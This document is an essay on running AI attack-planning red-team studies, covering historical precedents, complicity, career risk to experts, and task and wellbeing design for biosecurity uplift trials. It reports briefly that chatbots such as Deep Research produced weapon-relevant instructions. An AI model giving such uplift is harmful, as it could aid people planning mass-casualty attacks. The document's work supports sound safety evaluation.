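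The physicists could read only unclassified literature. They had to communicate with the committee overseeing them in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer by facial expression. The law treated whatever they designed as secret from the moment they wrote it down, which Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, calls "born classified". The physicists finished their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of effort, almost half of it spent on documentation.

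The physicists chose the harder of two known types of design, partly because they found it the more appealing problem. Two reviewers, Eby and Germain, objected that a real small country might care more about quick results. The physicists' choice is a warning to anyone who commissions such a study, because experts who enjoy solving a dangerous problem can take the work further than the study's question requires.

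The laboratory told the physicists the result in April 1967, after a hypothetical test, and the committee baked them a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". A weapons designer told them that the explosion would have been on the scale of Hiroshima. However, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) reports that Eby and Germain thought the designers' confidence in the yield was unwarranted, and that the historian Alex Wellerstein finds nothing in the summary report to suggest that anyone else expected the design to work as planned.

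Either way, the design could have given only limited help to someone else building a bomb. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the limit on building one was access to nuclear material, not scientific knowledge. The US government has nevertheless kept most of the design, and the whole reading list, secret for almost sixty years. It did allow people to know that the physicists had used only open sources and had succeeded. Even that may have helped someone. Burr quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, as saying in 1945 that the biggest secret had been that the bomb went off. Organisers who keep every plan secret but announce that the plans were good may therefore still help someone build a weapon.

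The experiment formally ended in September 1968. The laboratory then showed Dobson and Selden its current technology and took them to the Nevada test site. Selden joined a division that designed weapons. He later became chief scientist of the US Air Force and helped plan how the country might respond to nuclear terrorism. Dobson left to teach physics at Beloit College in Wisconsin.

Dobson told Burkeman that showing decision makers how easily someone could design a bomb was very different from helping to build a more compact thermonuclear weapon. He called the second "an acceleration of the arms race" and did not want to do it. Both jobs would have used the same skills for the same employer, but they differed in their purpose and in what they would add to. On Kutz's account, Dobson had been willing to join a project to inform the government but not one to improve its arsenal.

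Selden may have made his choice knowing this difference and thinking that designing weapons for his country was not wrong. Two people can agree about everything a study contributes and still disagree about whether what it contributes to is wrong, and neither theory of complicity can settle that disagreement.

Of the three physicists, only Dobson left weapons research or the laboratory that did it. Three people are too few to prove anything, but a study can introduce experts to colleagues, equipment and a paid career in work they would once have refused. Experts who are willing to join a study but go no further should decide where to stop before the study begins.

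### A list of toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to search for new drugs, found out how hard it is to see such a stopping point in advance. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that conference organisers asked the company to speak about how others could misuse this technology. The company's scientists adjusted the software to look for toxic molecules and left it running, and in less than six hours it had proposed about 40,000.

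Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how two of the scientists, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, reacted when the software predicted that many of the molecules would be more toxic than one of the deadliest known nerve agents. They felt uncomfortable and wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line simply by running the program. They decided not to narrow the list further or test anything. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist who had no part in the work, thought their "ethical intuition was exactly right".

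Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues then published an account of the episode, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They wrote that they had crossed a grey moral boundary, and that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

The list itself would probably contribute little to any future attack. Its predictions may be wrong, and an attacker would still have to choose a molecule, make it and use it. The published warning may have mattered more, since attackers as well as regulators could learn from it that the idea works. Urbina and colleagues judged that regulators and other companies needed to hear it. That judgement is defensible, but they could not take the warning back if they were wrong.

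Urbina and Ekins seem to have stopped in the right place. Their audience needed to know that the software could propose such molecules, but not which were the most promising. Ranking them would have made the work much more dangerous without adding much to the warning. An organiser can apply the same test to each stage of an attack-planning study by asking whether the sponsor will learn more about the model from the next step or whether it will only improve the plan. Urbina and Ekins began to worry only after they had seen the results, but it is best to ask before the work starts.

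### Complicity in a future attack

The answers to these questions depend on the expert's job in an attack-planning study. Graders who submit only scores contribute almost nothing to an attack, and those who explain a plan's flaws contribute somewhat more. A virologist who spends two days getting the best possible plan out of a strong model may produce something that has never existed before. If that plan leaked and someone used it, the virologist would have contributed to the attack.

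Whether the plans could leak depends mostly on the organiser, although no organiser can erase what participants remember. Experts are entitled to ask who will hold the plans, for how long, and who will destroy them. Containment was easier for the Nth Country physicists, who worked in a guarded laboratory under a law that made their notes secret. A private company has no such law to rely on unless a government classifies the work.

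The study may also make an attack less likely if the developer then fixes the model, as Amazon did. A risk of leakage may be acceptable in a study that can lead to a safer model, even if the same risk would be unacceptable in a study nobody will act on. Lepora and Goodin would still count that risk against taking part, and would expect the expert to be able to explain what justified it.

Some experts also worry about the law. The bans in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 depend mainly on purpose. The biological treaty bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. The chemical treaty allows toxic chemicals for purposes such as protection against chemical weapons, if the types and quantities fit that purpose. Both forbid states to help anyone else acquire such weapons. A defensive study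 that stays on paper involves no germs or chemicals and has a protective purpose. But the treaties bind governments, which apply them to individuals through national law, so the organiser should have a lawyer check the rules wherever participants will work. Even if the study is lawful, experts may still question whether taking part is moral, because an attacker who stole the plan could use it whatever its author intended.

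### Complicity with the sponsor

Keeping the plans secure does not address the concerns of experts who object to the sponsor. They may believe that AI companies are building something reckless, and that a study helps them by letting a company say it has tested its model.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technology behind current AI, made the case for withdrawing in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He told researchers that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model (Bengio, 2026). A few weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he had criticized the companies for offering no convincing technical solution to the catastrophic risks they admit their products pose.

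Bengio grants that people have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He has an interest in the outcome, since the letter invites readers to join organisations like his non-profit, LawZero. He was also writing to people who work in AI, not to a microbiologist whom a company hires for two days of grading. His argument applies to the microbiologist only if the study helps the company to release its models.

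Taking part may sometimes make an expert complicit. Specialists whose judgement carries as much weight as it did in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 contribute heavily to the release decision, whichever way it goes. They act as a check on the company if a bad result can delay or change the release, but they mainly give it reassurance to show others if it would go ahead regardless.

People who stay at AI companies often reason as George's older colleague did. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said of its staff that "they believe no one else will act responsibly", according to Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and says the company is trying its best but has no plan to solve the problem for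 superintelligence. He also thinks the risk from present models is low, so someone could share his fears and still see little wrong in testing those models.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to test AI systems from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes colleagues who feel that they can either leave and let less conscientious people take over, or stay and risk "participating in enormous harm". He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He doubts that the public will demand restraint while it cannot see what AI companies are doing, and wants the companies to submit to independent assessment.

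Outside testing addresses much of Kutz's concern, because METR's staff can examine a company's models without sharing its aims. It does less to address the concern about contribution, since a company can quote a favourable assessment from METR as easily as one from its own staff, and perhaps to greater effect. Outsiders may also see less than insiders. An expert with rare knowledge might do more good inside the company, provided that it will listen.

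Coxon, Hubinger and Benton all worked on AI full time. Biologists and chemists who take part in a study usually have a looser connection to the sponsor, and it is harder to say what they have joined. Levine asks a similar question about a journalist who travels with a military unit that kills a civilian. A reporter there to record what happens has not joined the unit's mission, but may come to share it. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* argues that people can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the institution they work in. On that view, an outside expert should worry less about being on a company's premises than about being there to fill a gap in its release procedure.

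Before agreeing to take part, experts can ask questions that help them judge whether they would be complicit. They can ask what result would stop or delay the model's release, who decides, whether the sponsor will publish an unfavourable finding, and whether they may disagree publicly. David Relman could criticise his sponsor's fixes but not name the model, so his objection put little pressure on the company.

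Reviewers should ask reluctant experts which wrong they are worried about. Someone who fears a leak may agree to grade plans without writing any, or may accept once the organiser explains how it will store and destroy the plans. Someone who objects to the sponsor will find these measures irrelevant, but might do the same work for a government laboratory or an independent body.

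## Estimating the damage to a participant's professional standing

Experts who think a study is worthwhile may still worry about who will learn that they took part. In April 2026, a scientist who works in the American Midwest spoke to The New York Times anonymously because he feared professional reprisal. He had put a question to Google's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes long reports, and it had produced 8,000 words of instructions. He thought they contained errors but could still have helped someone who meant harm.

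The article does not identify whom the Midwestern scientist feared, and it gives no sign that anyone had hired him, which may explain some of the fear. A hired red-teamer can show people a contract, but someone who tests a public chatbot alone can only insist that he meant well, which others may find hard to check. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had shut down work by several scientists who were using its models. The company could not tell whether their purpose was legitimate, because research that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a pathogen. A record of the Midwestern scientist's question would be equally ambiguous.

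No published case found so far shows a scientist losing a job, a grant or a security clearance over an attack-planning study. This is only mildly reassuring, because both the scientist and the employer would have reason to keep such a case quiet.

### What protected Relman and Esvelt

David Relman and Kevin Esvelt let the newspaper name them in the same article. Seniority probably helped Relman, who is well established at Stanford and has advised the federal government. It explains less about Esvelt, who did not yet have tenure, the permanent post that protects American academics from dismissal for unpopular work. His tenure took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt Granted Tenure*, which lists the newspaper's coverage of his chatbot work among his achievements. He may have known in April that he would get it, and he was already famous for his work on gene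 drives, a way of spreading a genetic change through a wild population. His case therefore suggests that a reputation in biosecurity matters as well as rank, but it doesn't show that untenured scientists can speak freely.

A reputation for biosecurity work gives other people an innocent explanation for conduct that might look suspicious. Colleagues will assume that a biosecurity researcher who asks a chatbot how to spread a disease is testing it, but they have to guess why a plant biologist would ask. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes how Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, walked into the White House in 2023 to brief officials, carrying a box of biological ingredients that a chatbot had helped to choose. An unknown postdoctoral researcher with the same box would have had to explain more about why he had it.

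Official permission can also protect a participant's reputation. Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that his team had the FBI's approval when it tested whether DNA suppliers would fill dangerous orders. Because of that approval, anyone who accused the team of recklessness would also have been accusing the FBI.

Esvelt has still drawn criticism. In Undark's *It's easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*, published a few years before the chatbot story, the biologist Zach Adelman complained of his "typical scare tactics". Milton Leitenberg, who has studied biological weapons since the 1960s, called Esvelt's testimony to Congress "unbelievably exaggerated". Both men objected to how large he thought the danger was, not to his thinking about attacks. A participant who speaks publicly about a study's results may likewise get a reputation for alarmism, even among people who don't object to red-teaming.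 Esvelt won tenure anyway, but the label might do more harm to someone with fewer achievements.

### The theory of dirty work

Sociologists use the term "dirty work" for jobs that a society wants done but looks down on people for doing. It comes from Everett Hughes, who spent a semester in Germany in 1948 and asked in a 1962 essay how ordinary Germans had let others commit atrocities on their behalf. Most later research concerns people in far more innocent occupations, such as prison officers and undertakers. Bickmeier, summarising Hughes in a dissertation, explains that some people do the dirty work so that everyone else can stay clean, and that outsiders then stop distinguishing the worker from the work.

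Work can carry a physical taint (handling rubbish or corpses), a social one (serving despised people) or a moral one (doing something that seems sinful or deceitful). The taint of attack planning is mostly moral. Ashforth and Kreiner's *Contextualizing Dirty Work* points out that tainted work can carry high prestige, as a defence lawyer's does, but that the taint still lowers that prestige somewhat. It also shows how much depends on what observers associate with the job. In one hospital, a morgue attendant always took off his bloodstained gown before entering the staff cafeteria, while surgeons often kept theirs on. The blood probably made people think of death when they saw it on the attendant and of saving lives when they saw it on the surgeons. Observers may similarly see an attack plan as defensive if a biosecurity expert wrote it and as sinister if anyone else did.

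Ashforth and Kreiner hold that disapproval from a "critical mass" of people is enough for a stigma to last. For a scientist, that critical mass may be very small, because a handful of people in one specialism often referee the papers, review the grants and sit on the hiring committees.

People who do dirty work nevertheless tend to think better of themselves than one might expect. In *How can you do it?*, Ashforth and Kreiner (1999) argue that this is because stigma draws workers together, and the group then helps its members defend their self-respect. Workers may reframe the job by giving it a better meaning ("we stop attacks"), recalibrate it by judging a month of unpleasant reading by the one serious flaw it exposed, or refocus on its cleaner parts, such as the virology. They also choose whom to compare themselves with, and give less weight to critics who don't understand the job.

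An AI company's permanent safety staff have colleagues who do the same tainted work and can help them live with it. A microbiologist who grades plans at home for a month goes back to a department where nobody else has done so. Occasional participants therefore have less support than full-time staff, although they do less of the work.

*Shouldering a silent burden* (Baran, Rogelberg and colleagues, 2012) examines a similar situation, in which one tainted task forms part of an otherwise respectable job. The study surveyed 499 workers at 62 American animal shelters, 317 of whom helped to put animals down. Those 317 reported more strain, less satisfaction with their work and more reluctance to discuss it with outsiders than the others did. One survey question was whether they hid what they did because they expected criticism. They were also more absorbed in their jobs, which fits the idea that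 people work hard to find meaning in a task that others dislike.

However, the survey recorded how workers behaved towards outsiders, not how outsiders treated them. Most of those who put animals down also did so often, whereas an expert may join only one study. An organiser can reasonably expect some participants to become guarded about their work. It is unknown how many of them would have met with disapproval if they had spoken openly.

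### Who might find out

The damage to an expert's career depends on whether someone learns about the work, whether they think badly of it, and how much power they have over the expert. The table applies these three factors to six audiences. Its entries are reasoned guesses, because nobody has asked these audiences what they think of people who take part in attack-planning studies.

| Audience | Favourable inference | Unfavourable inference | What they could do |
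|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues and supervisors | The expert is helping to make AI safer | The expert enjoys the subject too much, or has sold out to the AI industry | Stop collaborating, write a lukewarm reference |
| Employer | The expert has useful outside contacts | The expert took an outside job without permission, and it may embarrass everyone | Forbid the work, discipline the expert |
| Funders | The expert understands the risks of biology | The expert is drawn to research that they restrict | Score an application lower |
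| Security-clearance officers | The expert is serving the country | The expert may let secrets slip, or has divided loyalties | Delay or withdraw a clearance |
| Journalists | The expert is a well-informed witness | A scientist took money to plan a massacre | Print a name beside an alarming headline |
| The public | The expert protects people | The expert has thought about how to kill them | Complain to the employer, harass the expert |

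Supervisors and employers deserve the most attention, because they are likely to find out about the participant's involvement and can do real harm. The only relevant survey covers a different group, 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) asked them what discouraged them from running studies with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated damage to their careers at only 0.93, compared with 2.6 for lack of time. But in interviews, a few people described acute career pressure. Such constraints fell hardest on junior researchers, who depend on their supervisors. One doctoral student, whose supervisor cared only about improving AI's test scores, planned to slip other interests into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research.

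These researchers were choosing what to study, and none of them had to explain to a supervisor why they had written an attack plan. Still, the pattern probably applies to experts who simulate weapons planning. A low average would not much help a junior scientist whose supervisor disapproves.

Funders are harder to predict. In the summer of 2026 the US health department formally banned "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, according to *Five Things* (2026), a newsletter on biodefence. Reading and scoring plans involves no experiments, so the ban gives a funder no reason to penalise a grader. But a virologist who depends on federal grants may fear that a reviewer will fail to distinguish grading from the banned research.

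Experts with a security clearance have a more definite reason for care, because the US guidelines for granting clearances treat some outside work as a possible concern. This includes work for organisations that analyse or publish material on defence or protected technology, and an attack-planning study could easily count. The expert would be sensible to ask their employer's security officer before signing anything, because failing to report the work may look worse than doing it.

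### What a confidentiality agreement takes away

AI companies commonly ask testers to sign confidentiality agreements. These agreements make it less likely that anyone will learn what an expert did, but they also prevent the expert from explaining the work if someone finds out.

Esvelt had questioned chatbots that anyone could use, so he could give The New York Times the transcripts. Google replied that its own biologists had found the information in its chats to be public and harmless, and an Anthropic manager disputed that a recipe from Claude would be of much practical use. The replies were uncomfortable for Esvelt, but readers heard both sides and he could answer. Relman could not tell the newspaper which product he had tested, so no company had to reply to him, and no colleague could check whether he had judged the model fairly.

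Silence also removes some of the usual defences against stigma. Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues, in *Normalizing dirty work*, interviewed managers in 18 tainted occupations and found that they countered the taint in four ways, which included confronting clients and the public about it and relying on "social buffers", people whose company shields the worker from outside opinion. A participant who isn't allowed to mention the study can't confront outsiders about it, and will struggle to find social buffers unless the other participants keep in touch.

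The expert may also lose credit for the work. MIT could praise Esvelt's chatbot work because the public knew about it. A promotion committee can learn little from a CV line that reads "confidential consultancy for an AI company", and a junior scientist who spent several weeks on such work may seem to have published less that year.

The sponsor, meanwhile, can still announce that outside experts tested its model. Colleagues who recognise a participant's specialism may assume that the participant approved of the release, even if their private report advised against it. This could be especially galling for an expert who already had doubts about the company. Anyone asked to sign a confidentiality agreement should find out whether it allows them to confirm that they took part, describe the job in general terms, and correct a false account of their views.

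### Doctors who assist at executions

Weapons experts have no history of professional punishment to learn from, but American doctors who help with executions do. The American Medical Association, the country's largest association of doctors, says in its code of ethics that a physician "must not participate in a legally authorized execution". Several other medical bodies take the same position.

Atul Gawande's *When Law and Ethics Collide* (2006) describes a federal court order that California have an anaesthesiologist supervise an execution or change its method. Medical associations protested loudly. Within two days, officials had found two anaesthesiologists willing to attend if their names were kept secret. Both withdrew after an appeals court added that they might have to give the prisoner more drugs themselves. Anonymity was enough to overcome their concerns about reputation, but not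 their moral objections once the task changed. Promising secrecy to an expert who is reluctant to simulate weapons planning may likewise fail to address the reason for their reluctance.

Gawande tracked down 15 medical professionals who had helped with executions and found them reluctant to talk even when he offered to withhold their names. However, there is little evidence that their profession punished such people. The American Board of Anesthesiology can revoke the certification of a doctor who takes part. But the Los Angeles Times' *Doctors assist in executions despite ethics rules* (2014) reports that when the board received a complaint about a Missouri anaesthesiologist called "M3" in court papers, it replied that it could not act without a name. Truthout's *Practicing Medicine on Death Row* reports that the AMA set no penalties, and that the national associations for nurses and emergency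 technicians had condemned the practice without punishing any member.

Doctors publicly named for assisting at executions could still avoid professional discipline. Arthur Zitrin, a retired professor of psychiatry, set out to expose such doctors and have professional bodies expel them. He reported Sanjeeva Rao, who had helped with executions in Georgia, to the American College of Physicians, but BioEdge's *Should US doctors help execute death row prisoners?* notes that Rao's membership had lapsed, so the college could not expel him. Critics also complained to the state medical board, and Relias Media's *MDs who observe executions challenged* lists this among the challenges that failed. Rao kept his licence, but articles naming him are still easy to find.

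The threat of punishment may have done more than punishment itself to keep doctors from taking part in executions. North Carolina executed 27 people between 2000 and 2006 and nobody in the years that followed. O'Brien and Roy-Fader (2016) attribute the change to a January 2007 warning from the state's medical board that it might discipline doctors who took part. The warning can't be the whole explanation, because the state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the board had no power to discipline them, and other lawsuits have also held up executions. But the warning did stop doctors from coming forward at first, although the board had not punished anyone. A rumour that a university or funder disapproves of attack-planning studies could similarly reduce the number of volunteers.

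Official condemnation can also misrepresent what colleagues think. *Physician Participation in Executions* (Emanuel and Bienen, 2001) discusses a survey in which a large minority of doctors were willing to take part in executions personally, most often because they saw it as a citizen's duty. Emanuel and Bienen were dismayed by this willingness and wanted states to stop hiding the identities of doctors who took part. A scientist who fears colleagues' contempt may therefore be overestimating it, though some of the surveyed doctors might have thought less of a colleague who actually took part in an execution.

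Experts who simulate planning an attack are even less likely to be formally punished than doctors who take part in executions have been. Those doctors break a rule of medicine by helping to kill someone, but the planners kill nobody, and no comparable rule forbids scientists to imagine an attack in order to prevent one. However, planners' identities are less well protected, because a private company can offer only a contract, while many states protect the identity of execution doctors by law.

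### Anthropologists in the Human Terrain System

In 2007 the US Army began sending teams that included social scientists to work alongside combat brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan. The programme, called the Human Terrain System, was supposed to help commanders understand the local population. That October the executive board of the American Anthropological Association published a statement disapproving of it. The board doubted that people in a war zone could freely consent to an interview with someone attached to an army, and feared that commanders might use the answers to choose targets. It also warned that local people would come to suspect anthropologists who had nothing to do with the military, and might harm them.

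A commission set up by the association went further in 2009 and concluded that the programme was not a legitimate use of anthropology. The association could not enforce this view, since anthropologists need no licence and it had stopped ruling on individual ethics complaints in the 1990s. Few of the social scientists who joined were anthropologists, although the statement may not be the reason. The Army closed the programme in 2014. The association's two verdicts show that a profession can condemn a whole line of work within months of hearing about it, but we cannot tell from them how many participants later failed to get a university post because they had joined.

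The difference from a paper study is even greater here. An attack-planning study involves no interviews with villagers, whereas the teams worked in real wars with informants they could endanger, and three of their social scientists were killed.

However, the board's worry about other anthropologists applies to some scientists. A virologist who collects samples abroad needs foreign laboratories and health ministries to believe that she is only studying disease. If they learned that she had written attack plans for an American company, they might turn her away, and perhaps also her colleagues, who never agreed to the study. She has more to lose than a virologist who works only in her own country.

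### When the work helps a career

Thinking about attacks has helped some experts' careers, as it did Robert Selden's after the Nth Country Experiment. Today AI companies advertise openly for people with similar knowledge. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic in July for specialists in misuse, ranging from explosives and nuclear weapons to financial scams. Most paid between about $250,000 and $300,000 a year. A spokesperson said the job titles name the exact harm to attract the right candidates. Experts who accept a title that includes "Radiological & Nuclear Harms" evidently don't expect to have to hide what they do.

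Other companies are recruiting as well. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* advertises for an expert in biological and chemical risks to lead its red-teaming. Upstarts Media found a more senior post at OpenAI paying over $460,000 plus shares, and noted that AI companies already employ former government agents and counter-terrorism experts. *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in October that Google's main AI laboratory was also approaching nuclear experts. Axios concludes that talent is choosing private companies over government.

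These adverts show that one kind of employer now values experience of simulating attacks. They are weaker evidence about universities, hospitals and public health agencies, where most biologists work and where a committee may know nothing about red-teaming.

Controversy can also help a scientist publish. Esvelt told the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours that controversy gets papers into *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, the journals that help a career most. He meant this as a criticism, because he thinks it rewards scientists for identifying viruses that could cause pandemics. But the reward goes to the people who write the paper, and a planner or grader usually supplies data for someone else's.

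There is little reporting on how the professions have reacted to the recruitment drive, but responses to the New York Times article give some idea of the mood among specialists. *This week in AIxBio*, a University of Virginia newsletter, recommended the article in its April 30, 2026 issue. A biodefence professional wrote in *Five Things* that they didn't love the article but were glad a major newspaper had covered the field. Neither seemed troubled that scientists had asked chatbots about weapons, but people who follow AI and biosecurity every week are the least likely to be troubled by it.

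The experts who gain most from this work often had the least to lose, because their colleagues already associate them with biosecurity. Lasting damage to them seems unlikely if they have their employer's permission and may say that they took part. A junior virologist from outside the field faces more risk, since one hostile supervisor could do more harm than all other audiences combined. Before accepting, the virologist could describe the job to their supervisor in general terms and see how they react, provided the invitation isn't confidential.

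## Choosing tasks and support that lower the burden

Organisers can protect participants with the least effort before they invite anyone, while the task, timetable and confidentiality terms are still easy to change. Every protection takes money or time, or limits the questions the study can answer. Choosing the task comes first, because someone who never has to write a complete attack plan will need less support afterwards.

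### A harmless substitute

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models help novices with the laboratory work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They did not ask anyone to do anything dangerous. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models.

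In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, participants tried to make a harmless virus that could not replicate by itself. The paper acknowledges that this virus is also simpler to build than some others. The researchers chose five tasks that did not cover the whole workflow, so even a participant who succeeded at all five would not have carried it out. Only 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it completed the three core tasks. The models are now well out of date, but the study's design is still useful to an organiser.

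Twenty-five participants stopped early or attended fewer than 35 sessions, 12 in the internet group and 13 in the AI group. The paper's text and tables give no reasons. Anyone who missed five sessions could fall below the threshold, and the sessions ran five days a week through the summer, so a job, an illness or boredom could explain an absence as easily as a moral objection could. Two people in the AI group left within 48 hours without using the models, which doesn't suggest that a model's output drove them away.

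An organiser also cannot conclude that nobody had moral qualms. Hong and colleagues regularly asked participants about effort, mental demand and frustration, but not about guilt or discomfort with the purpose of the work. Average frustration fell slightly in both groups between the first and last weeks, although the last week's average excluded people who had left. The researchers surveyed people who withdrew to find out whether they had broken the rules on using AI, and could easily have added a question about why they were leaving.

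The substitute cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to a METR (2026) post by a co-author of the trial. The co-author regards finding skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money.

The trial also left out everything that makes attack planning unpleasant, so it can't be used to answer questions about planning. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, choose a target or avoid the police. They had no hostile intent, so the trial could not show what someone with hostile intent would do with the same help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this kind of gap "construct underrepresentation", where a test covers only part of the ability it is supposed to measure. The co-author likewise wrote in the post that the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory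 work. A harmless substitute can therefore spare experts from planning an attack only if the sponsor's question is about a practical skill.

Experts still took part, but as advisers. The ten advisers, including specialists in biosecurity and virology, commented on the study's design, considered the risks of publishing the results and approved publication. An expert who refuses to write a weapons plan may be willing to advise on a study in this way.

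### Splitting the plan

On paper, an organiser can achieve something similar by giving each planner one stage of an attack. Experts can also grade the stages separately. Gupta and colleagues told their graders to score each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, although the graders could see the whole plan.

No published study found so far tests whether splitting a plan into stages for different planners reduces distress. Splitting should reduce complicity in a future attack, because each planner contributes less and nobody leaves remembering a complete plan. These benefits disappear if the organiser joins the stages together. Planners also need to know what the stages would produce if combined. If the organiser hides this to make the work feel innocent, a planner who finds out later may reasonably feel worse than one who knew from the start.

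The cost to the study is that nobody can work out the quality of a whole plan from separate stages. The Active Site results show how large the error can be. In the internet group, 55%, 18% and 12% of participants completed the three core tasks. If success at one task had nothing to do with success at another, the share completing all three would have been:

0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12 ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%

Multiplying the success rates for the separate tasks predicts that about one person in a group of 76 would complete them all, but five did. This is partly because participants had to keep cells alive before they could try to produce the virus, and because people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. Five is a small number, but an organiser who multiplied success rates from different planners could make the same mistake and seriously underestimate what one capable person could do. Splitting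 the work between planners therefore suits a study of which stages a model helps with, but not a study of whether one person could finish.

### Dropping the persona, or offering grading

Gupta and colleagues fixed the weapon, the target and the budget for their planners, so the persona's life history could influence few other decisions. The planners could have worked from a short list of limits on money, skill and time, and written "the attacker would" instead of "I will".

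Nobody has compared plans written with and without a persona. The persona's life history probably matters more when planners choose their own targets or decide how much risk to accept, and a study without a persona may be harder to compare with earlier studies that used one. A small pilot could settle whether the persona makes a difference. If graders can't tell the two kinds of plan apart, the persona makes the work more unpleasant with no scientific benefit.

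Experts who decline to write plans may agree to grade them. This arrangement works well if the study concerns amateurs, but it cannot show how much a model would help another expert. According to METR, studies of expert teams are essential, and recruiting for them is harder than recruiting novices. Having experts only grade also means that someone else must write the plans. The non-specialists who wrote the Amazon plans knew less about the field, so they were less able to judge what they were agreeing to. Non-specialist writers need at least as much support as the experts.

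Graders also have to do some of the attacker's reasoning. Gupta and colleagues told them not to supply missing details, but also not to mark down a plan for brief notes if they were fairly sure the writer could have said more with more time. To decide that, a grader has to imagine the missing steps. Organisers could remove this burden by giving planners enough time and telling graders to score only what is on the page.

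### Support before, during and after the work

Pendse and colleagues suggest that AI testers borrow protective habits from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. No trial found so far has tested any of the seven measures below on AI testers. The evidence is strongest for shorter hours and contact with colleagues, which surveys of people who handle harmful content link to lower strain. An organiser who can adopt only two measures should choose those.

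**Content warnings.** An organiser could arrange a short call with a former participant, since a warning that "some material may be distressing" gives a biosecurity expert very little information. Conflict photographers prepare by asking someone who has handled similar material what it was like and which parts affected them most, and then imagining themselves coping well. The former participant should describe the kind of material but not say how good the plans were, since that could influence a grader's scores.

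**Opt-outs by topic.** Participants should be able to cross subjects off a list without giving a reason. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) discusses earlier research in which employees who raised ethical concerns about AI took a personal risk by doing so. A participant who has to explain a refusal to the head of the study may feel a similar risk. With opt-outs, some topics will have too few people. The two groups may also stop being comparable if participants choose after learning whether they will have the model. The organiser can prevent this second problem by collecting the lists before assigning anyone to a group.

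**Limits on hours.** Some journalists treat disturbing material like radiation, which does more harm as the dose increases. Limiting the dose is hard when experts are scarce. Graders in the Amazon study read more than forty plans each on average, and a limit of twenty would have required about 140 experts instead of 67. Grading only half of the plans would also reduce exposure, but would widen the margin of error by about 40%. Gupta and colleagues reduced grading with less of a tradeoff by calling in an extra grader only when two scores were far apart.

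Therapists' organisations also vary each person's cases. A grader could similarly alternate between attack plans and ordinary laboratory protocols, though this lengthens the job and may require specialists to grade material outside their field.

**Company during sessions.** The Amazon study had one facilitator for every 5 to 15 planners. Facilitators checked in with planners, solved technical problems and checked that the plans were complete. Gupta and colleagues describe no support for wellbeing. Someone responsible for getting a finished plan is poorly suited to handle a planner's request to stop. A second staff member with no stake in the plan could take that role.

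Contact between participants can weaken a study's results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that participants who know each other or work in the same place may share information about the task. Planners who are each given one stage could also combine their work into a whole plan. Active Site kept its two groups in separate rooms. Graders can talk about how the work feels at any time, and about the plans once they have submitted their scores.

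**Leaving the role.** Actors use "de-roling", a set of habits that remind them who they are apart from the character. One method is to think of the character as a separate person, perhaps a friend. Pendse and colleagues recognise that a tester may not want to befriend a malicious user, and suggest picturing the user as a co-worker instead. That may still be too close for someone playing a mass murderer. The researchers also suggest using a separate computer account, which is easier to adopt. A planner can log out of it, leave the room and spend ten minutes on something unrelated before going home. The organiser should pay for those ten minutes, or people will skip them. De-roling is less necessary in a study without a persona.

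**Debriefing.** Debriefing is a conversation with others about what playing the part was like, whereas de-roling concerns the self. For testers, Pendse and colleagues recommend discussing how it felt to succeed as well as which methods worked. This could help a planner who is disturbed by having been good at the job. A group conversation should wait until everyone has finished scoring, and the confidentiality agreement must allow it. Pendse and colleagues think existing agreements may not cover a tester's feelings, but the agreement should say explicitly that participants may discuss their own reactions with anyone, so that they don't have to guess.

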